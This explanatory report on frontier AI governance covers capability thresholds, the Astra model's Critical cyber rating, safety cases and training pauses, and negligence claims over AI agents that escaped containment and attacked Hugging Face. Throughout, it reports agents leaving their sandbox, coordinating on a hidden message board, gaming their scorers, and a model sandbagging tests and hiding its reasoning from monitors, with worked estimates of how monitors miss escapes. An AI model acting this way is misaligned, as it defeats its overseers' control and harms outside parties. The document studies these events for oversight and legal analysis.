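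The version of Anthropic's policy then in force explicitly required the company to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The precaution also had fairly small drawbacks. The new filters blocked a narrow range of requests about weapons, and Anthropic released the model the same day it announced them.

OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule. Its advisory group weighs all the evidence to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, although staff start preparing safeguards once a model appears likely to cross one. In practice, the company has been more cautious than the text requires. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, for Bloomberg, that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Two months later, it released the first model it treated as High.

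Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cybersecurity alert in 2025, and Google's staff judged that it had not reached the critical level. The method works if abilities improve gradually, but a sudden jump between tests could take a model past both levels at once.

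The "cannot rule out" standard still depends on how much chance of error a company accepts, because nobody can rule anything out completely. A company that accepts a 5% chance of being wrong will restrict far fewer models than one that accepts 0.1%, and none of the three companies has published its figure. As models improve, the threshold also stops distinguishing between them, because a company can never rule the ability out once every new model gets full marks on the tests. Anthropic cited such ambiguous results as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026.

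### Astra and the Critical threshold

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity got its first real use in August 2026. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws, and build working attacks on them, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

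On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It had rated no earlier model above High. OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements, but let other work continue.

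OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule for Critical models. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The published framework sets out a High standard but not a Critical one. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

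Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how much evidence the rule requires before development must halt. If OpenAI must first establish that a model has reached the Critical threshold, it could keep working on Astra until it had done so. If the halt applies as soon as the company cannot rule that level out, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August, unless the security controls announced that day counted as a Critical standard. The framework supports the first reading somewhat better. It mentions a halt only for models that reach the threshold. For a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, the framework requires additional safeguards, which is roughly what the company imposed. Still, a rule for the most dangerous models should specify which standard of evidence applies.

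OpenAI made the finding on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

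These results show the kind of ability the threshold describes, but they don't establish that it extends to "many" critical systems. Outside tests were mixed on this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, found that the average success rate on one set of scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Astra also did better than Sol on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, but it left most of the medium and hard tasks unsolved and solved none at the highest level. A model can fail most hard tasks and still be very dangerous, since an attacker needs only one way in. Even so, someone who read "many" strictly could have waited for more evidence.

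The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported stronger evidence on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* describes how both models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. The institute concluded that this supported the Critical rating for both models. The result is most relevant to the second way of reaching the threshold, which is attacking a protected target when given a general goal. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

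That result came almost three months after OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A company that insisted on independent proof before adding safeguards would have treated Astra as only High until then. By acting on doubt, OpenAI gained the 25 days between its first announcement and its own finding, and the later evidence suggests that the alarm was correct. Low scores would not have settled the matter either, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, without the company's monitors noticing.

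As a precaution, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported the company's admission that this would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. If Astra had turned out not to be dangerous, defenders would have lost that help unnecessarily. The cut-off should therefore be higher for a safeguard that keeps the model from defenders than for one that only protects it from thieves.

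### Moving the line

A company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it when a model gets close. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. Persuasion was one of the risks it rated. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped both the medium limit and the persuasion category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, the highest level the old rule allowed for release.

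OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society had to respond but did not think this excused the company. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law and which has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". This is one of the four systemic risks that the European Code of Practice requires companies to assess, and a company cannot remove a risk from that list by rewriting its own framework.

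The medium limit was also flawed, because OpenAI applied it by repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses dangerous requests will do badly on such a test and look safe until someone finds a way around the refusals. Version 2 instead requires the company to examine each safeguard separately and conclude that together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a better method but a vaguer standard. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch judged version 2 clearly better overall but not much of a commitment, since it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. In one set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, but the framework sets no refusal rate that would count as enough.

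On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the Level 3 protections, Anthropic also narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer included stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic may have been right that few companies could meet the older requirement, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company was correcting a flawed rule or excusing itself from one it couldn't meet.

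The companies generally argue in their defence that fixed rules would soon be wrong, and the Astra case supports this. OpenAI revised its framework too late in that case, and its staff had to work out what Critical safeguards should be after the model existed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training as still in progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

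One remedy would let companies tighten a threshold immediately but apply a looser one only to models whose training began after the company published it. OpenAI could then have added a Critical standard the day it became worried about Astra, but Anthropic could not have relaxed its security rule for a model it was about to release. The remedy would also stop a company from using a looser rule during the 30 days that California allows before publication.

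### If a rival goes first

OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) described this clause as a willingness to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The company did not invoke the clause when it released Astra.

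Google DeepMind has likewise warned that it may adopt some protections only if other companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by narrowing its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3 of its policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It largely limits the promise to delay to cases where Anthropic leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

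The argument for these clauses is sound. A safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so the threshold for restricting a model rises. If a rival's unprotected model already gives novices everything they need, a second company that refuses them mainly inconveniences its own customers. It may also help to have the more careful company at the frontier, where it can study the most capable models.

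But the argument fails when every company relies on it. Suppose one careless release creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Four other companies respond by relaxing their safeguards, and each adds 0.2 percentage points, which it considers too small an increase to be meaningful. The total is now 1.8%, nearly double, and all four have complied with a clause like OpenAI's. Requiring each company to stay safer than the rival doesn't prevent this, because they are all comparing themselves with the least careful company.

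Companies could limit the damage by considering the combined effect of all of them relaxing their safeguards at once, but none knows what the others will do. They also have a commercial reason to conclude that a rival's safeguards are worse than their own. A government evaluator with access to all five models could check that conclusion. A legal minimum for every developer would make the careless release that starts the process less likely.

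## Safety cases and the conditions for training and release

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, but the danger also depends on how the developer handles it. A model that can break into hardened systems is much less dangerous in an isolated cluster with people ready to switch it off than with an internet connection and no supervision. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, so conditions that applied only at release would have come too late. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points to the staff's decisions about how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, what to do when the agents were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. Two companies with the same model could make very different decisions.

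Developers have started to set conditions for training a model, deploying it internally and releasing it to the public. They usually use a safety case to show that a project meets these conditions.

### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI companies use them to justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

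A safety case makes a claim, argues for it, gives evidence, and lists the conditions under which it lapses. Suppose a company wants to spend ten weeks training a model called Dogwood by reinforcement learning. A very short safety case might read:

- Claim: the chance that Dogwood gets out of its training cluster without anyone stopping it in time is below 1 in 1,000.
- Argument: Dogwood would have to try to get out, the containment would have to fail, and the monitors would have to miss the escape. The chances are at most 10%, 5% and 10%, which multiply to 1 in 2,000.
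- Evidence: in 30 smaller rehearsal runs, no model tried to get out. Hired attackers broke the containment in one of 100 attempts. The monitors missed 8 of 200 staged escapes.
- Lapse: the case no longer holds if Dogwood does far better on hacking tests than the rehearsal models did, if someone finds a new hole in the containment, or if nobody can explain a serious alert. The run then stops until the team has rewritten the case.

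Each test result supports its figure with about 95% confidence, provided that the tests resemble the real run. They may not, since Dogwood will be more capable than the rehearsal models. The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently, but a model skilled enough to break the containment is probably good at evading monitors too. If the monitors would miss half of such a model's escapes, the overall chance is 1 in 400 and the claim is false. Because the argument is written down, a critic can find the assumption of independence.

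Requiring a safety case also puts the burden of proof on the company. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a model would stay available if the evidence was evenly balanced. If the company needs an accepted safety case before training, the same evidence would leave Dogwood untrained. This reduces false negatives but delays some harmless projects whose developers cannot prove them harmless. Someone still has to choose the risk limit of 1 in 1,000, and the same company could get a much riskier run approved by claiming only to meet a limit of 1 in 50.

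### The August pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter writer that the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported.

Right after the incident, OpenAI halted not only reinforcement learning but any work in its research clusters where frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job separately and let it resume once it met new security requirements. The requirements were strictest for jobs involving Astra, many of which were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first.

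OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It first wanted to use smaller runs to observe how its models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. An inspector could tell whether a job was running in the new isolated environment, but not whether OpenAI had enough evidence of alignment, because the company did not specify how much it needed.

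OpenAI was more exact about alerts. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible because short pauses are cheap. In a run on 25,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, an unnecessary hour's pause wastes $50,000. If a real breach could cause $10 billion of damage and the pause would prevent it, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 200,000.

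### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the model's Critical rating. The company's framework allows the release of a model with that rating if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the conditions, some of which applied before public release. The company isolated Astra more strictly than earlier models, encrypted saved copies of it and monitored everything it did, including its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Staff could not use the model internally until it had passed an alignment evaluation.

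For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, and to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that paying users and software developers would get access over the following week. Their access did not include all of the model's cyber abilities. The Japanese technology site ITmedia NEWS reported in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) that OpenAI would open the advanced functions in steps through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

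These conditions are substantial, but monitoring, one of the safeguards, had become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks.

OpenAI considers alignment its main protection and monitoring an additional one. It reports that Astra respects security boundaries better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. However, the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitors caught half as much of it. The other alignment tests make that unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when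 a model is better at hiding its reasoning.

### The September pause and what followed

On 20 September, seventeen days after the release, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October. In August, the company had said it designed its network controls so that a single compromise would not by itself give a model internet access. Either the research model was running without those controls or they did not work well enough. So the evidence for resuming work after the August pause had been too weak, at least for work on that model.

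At the prices above, an eleven-day pause on 25,000 chips would waste about $13 million, which is worth paying to eliminate a 0.13% chance of $10 billion in damage. Falling behind competitors probably costs a frontier company far more than pausing the chips, which can do other work in the meantime.

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training on 28 September, during the pause. The company believes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. It calls this "an aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge with each generation of models, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Training resumed three days after publication, so the first runs after the pause probably had less than a full safety case.

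*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the guidelines. Under the guidelines, the documentation should cover alignment, containment and monitoring, the same barriers as in Dogwood's case. The company should also find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. Dogwood's 30 clean rehearsals would prove very little if the models had recognised them as rehearsals.

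The guidelines also set out who has to approve a run. A different team member looks for holes in the case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they judge independently, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound case, at least one of them will veto it 27% of the time. In practice, reviewers who read the same document and work for the same company will tend to make the same mistakes, so the vetoes will catch fewer flaws than this calculation suggests.

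If someone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run immediately. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI's researchers should look for the cause, and the company should publish the findings and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible.

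By 18 November, some of this had become a requirement. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. During research, the company focuses on containment, since nobody yet knows how the model will behave. Before and during internal deployment, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, because staff may connect the model to the company's code and systems. At release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

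OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the August procedure, it could take about an hour to reach that order, with up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 to investigate it. The September pause happened because a model reached the internet. If monitors detect that failure now, work stops automatically without waiting for a human decision, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

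Under SB 53, California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the safety framework it published to comply with the law, but the training conditions may not be part of that framework. The framework's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around the company's oversight. Unless OpenAI adds the training conditions to the framework, it could probably drop them without breaking SB 53's requirement to follow the framework.

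### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework requires a reviewed safety argument before release, a form of safety case that the company adopted before OpenAI did. In September 2025 the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's policy relies more on periodic risk reports, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models, given its safeguards.

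| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Isolation, monitoring and a safety case, which OpenAI is still developing | Protection against theft; a promise to delay, mostly limited to cases where Anthropic leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Protection against theft, which increases with the model's abilities |
| Internal deployment | An alignment evaluation that can block use, then monitoring | Risk reports that also cover some internal models | A reviewed argument for large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
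| Release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Protection against misuse for models above its thresholds | A reviewed argument for models at a critical level |

OpenAI now has the most detailed conditions for training, partly because its own agents escaped. According to Axios, Anthropic responded to the August pause by arguing that its guardrails already prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what evidence would have led Anthropic to stop.

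Google's approach requires a safety case only after a model has reached a dangerous level, so a model that becomes dangerous halfway through training can do harm before anyone has to write one. OpenAI's guidelines would require the safety case earlier, when there is less evidence to put in it.

### A proposal for shared limits

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. In October OpenAI promised concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier", which would combine collective action by the leading laboratories with government intervention, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The first proposal appeared on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and OpenAI.

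One proposal is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, so every developer would in effect need a safety case to continue. If all of them had to meet the same conditions, none would have to relax its safeguards to keep up with the least careful developer.

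OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is a simple function of the pretraining loss that Pachocki had already proposed as a measure:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity contains the same information as loss, so it also misses gains from reinforcement learning, which the other tests would have to detect.

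*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but that it has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass. Those details could determine which models are blocked. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so a rule that each new model must be at least as easy to monitor as the last would have blocked it, but a rule that monitoring must be "sufficient" might have allowed it.

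In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is right if each developer judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an outside body decides whether developers have made their case, because even a movable limit would then stop a company that could not justify passing it.

### Who should judge a safety case

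The company that writes a safety case benefits if people believe it. Britain's Ministry of Defence learned how dangerous this can be from the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the Nimrod's safety case only a few years earlier.

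Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod aircraft. Fuel could come into contact with a very hot pipe, a weakness that had gone unnoticed for decades. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it handed over the safety case as complete. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

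Independent review does not always catch a flawed safety case. The Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, supported BAE's safety case without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave still saw a use for safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and to be called "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. He also called for a stronger, independent regulator of military aviation, which the ministry created in 2010.

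OpenAI's dissent report partly applies this lesson by giving someone the job of finding what could go wrong. But its author works for OpenAI and needs to feel safe criticising a run that the company's leaders want to start. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press. Colleagues who are afraid will write weaker dissents, even if the company had good reasons to dismiss the three researchers.

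Outside reviewers depend on OpenAI for access, though not for their careers. In November OpenAI started a pilot in which evaluators from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its work from inside the company. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported on 5 December that six Apollo evaluators were due to spend four months there. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", but OpenAI called his description a mischaracterisation.

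The scope matters because a safety case can be wrong even when each part looks sound. A reviewer who saw only Dogwood's monitoring tests could confirm that the monitors missed 8 of 200 staged escapes. The reviewer would have to examine the containment as well to discover that a model able to break it would also evade the monitors.

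## Negligence and recklessness claims against AI developers

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Many of the suits over general-purpose models concern chatbots and their users. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes two negligence counts and accuses Sam Altman personally of "reckless and willful conduct", according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

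A cyberattack by OpenAI's agents the following month is a better test of how the law treats development, because no customer was involved and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. OpenAI told Axios that month that it had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, because a model that refuses to hack would score misleadingly low.

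OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the company's account of what it saw and when.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training and left messages for one another | An internal team noticed an agent doing each of these things |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software store | A security alert led staff to the test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
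| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the takeover, took the store offline, closed the known holes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Noticed, stopped the tests, connected them to Hugging Face's intrusion and disclosed its role |

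Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found from the agents' records that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

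Before the attack, the staff who handled the June alert had identified the message board. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand in early July that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. OpenAI found this pattern only when it reviewed its records after the attack.

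### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Bonta alleges that the attack at issue was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. This wording leaves the main question open, because ignoring the signs may be reckless, while missing them may only be negligent.

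The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the specific allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The agents' other alleged targets include foreign government databases holding health information.

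The two claims in the caption are unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires the state to prove negligence. An ordinary negligence claim compensates the plaintiff for its own losses, but Bonta mainly wants a court to change how OpenAI operates.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed what it said. If OpenAI told the public that its tests were under constant oversight and they were not, the state could win that part of the case without the court deciding how much care the tests required.

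A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The state therefore has good reason to stress what OpenAI knew. It also has to persuade the court that an experiment on a company's own computers can interfere with a public right, so it argues that a future escape could harm anyone who depends on an internet connection.

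Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can reach $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe at most $400,000 between them. The total could be far higher if a court counted violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

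OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI answered subpoenas with a small amount of mostly public information and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

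### Duty, causation and harm

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI in negligence for its losses. People and companies ordinarily have a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others, whether or not they sell anything. A chemicals company that damages a neighbour's house during an experiment is responsible in the same way as one that sells an unstable product, so OpenAI could not avoid this duty by pointing out that it never released the model.

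Hugging Face would have more trouble recovering damages for the type of harm it suffered. It presumably lost staff time and had to replace passwords and rebuild servers, but nobody was hurt, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that local businesses could not recover lost income, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face has a better argument than those businesses because the agents took control of its machines, but OpenAI could reply that the machines still worked.

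This objection would not apply if the agents had instead disabled hospital equipment and injured patients. OpenAI's liability would then be much clearer, even though its decision to resume testing on 7 July would have been no more or less careful. Negligence law compensates people after an injury and was never meant to judge every risky decision, so it is a weak guide to how careless a company was when its conduct causes a loss that the law does not readily compensate.

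Causation has two parts, and Hugging Face would first have to show that the attack would not have happened without OpenAI's carelessness. This is easy if the careless act was resuming the tests, because the agents could not have attacked while switched off. If the careless act was failing to monitor the agents, Hugging Face would have to show that a monitor would have caught them in time. OpenAI has supplied useful evidence on this point. It later ran the automatic review system from its products on some records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

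The harm must also be of the kind that made the conduct careless. OpenAI could point out that its agents escaped through an unknown flaw and used passwords that other people had left exposed online. Courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, so an unexpected route is a weak defence. It is especially weak here because the test measured whether models could find and exploit flaws. If Hugging Face had been careless about security, a court could reduce the compensation it receives.

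### How courts decide breach

Breach is the main issue in most negligence cases, and a defendant's best evidence is often that it followed industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand considered how much this evidence should help a defendant. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so neither captain heard the forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios.

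Hand held them liable anyway. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and he thought a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Courts still treat custom as evidence of what is reasonable, but they don't let an industry set its own legal standard.

Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is partly an appeal to custom. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This shows only that other companies had similar accidents. To rely on custom, OpenAI would need to show that those companies took similar precautions, for instance that they too would have resumed testing two days after discovering that agents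 had taken over an internal system. Even then, a court could decide, as Hand did, that the whole industry was careless.

Technical standards work in a similar way. A plaintiff can cite a standard the developer ignored, such as the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a developer can cite one it followed. Standards influence juries most when they are specific. Advice to monitor a system in proportion to its risks gives a jury little help in deciding whether someone at OpenAI should have been reading the agents' messages on 8 July.

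A company's own safety framework can also be evidence, but states treat it differently. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider an employer's safety rules when judging what care required. New York's highest court took a narrower view in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule is not negligent if the rule demands more than ordinary care. Alder, the imaginary developer, promised three weeks of outside testing and allowed two days. A California jury could hear about the broken promise, while a New York court might dismiss a claim based on it if two days was ordinary care.

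A framework can also show that the company foresaw the danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists cybersecurity among the few areas where a model could cause severe harm, so the company would struggle to argue that harm from a dangerous cyber model was unforeseeable. But a developer that followed a detailed framework could use its test results and sign-offs as evidence of care, though the value of that evidence depends on how demanding the framework was.

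The stricter rules OpenAI adopted after the attack will probably not help prove that it was careless before. American courts generally do not admit later safety improvements as evidence of earlier negligence, because defendants might otherwise delay making them. Many courts do not extend this protection to a company's investigation of what went wrong, so the technical report is more likely to be admitted as evidence.

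### Negligence or recklessness on the known facts

The decision most open to criticism was to resume cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI had reasons to think this was safe. Staff had taken the compromised store offline, removed shared passwords from new jobs, blocked the routes they knew about and told the store's manufacturer about the flaw. These measures repaired the software but did not address the behaviour of the agents, which had defeated OpenAI's controls in late May and again in late June.

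Suppose, using invented figures, that another two weeks of investigation would have cost OpenAI $5 million and that an attack on an outside company would do $50 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, resuming was negligent if the investigation would have reduced the chance of an attack by more than 10 percentage points. A reduction that large seems likely after two failures in six weeks.

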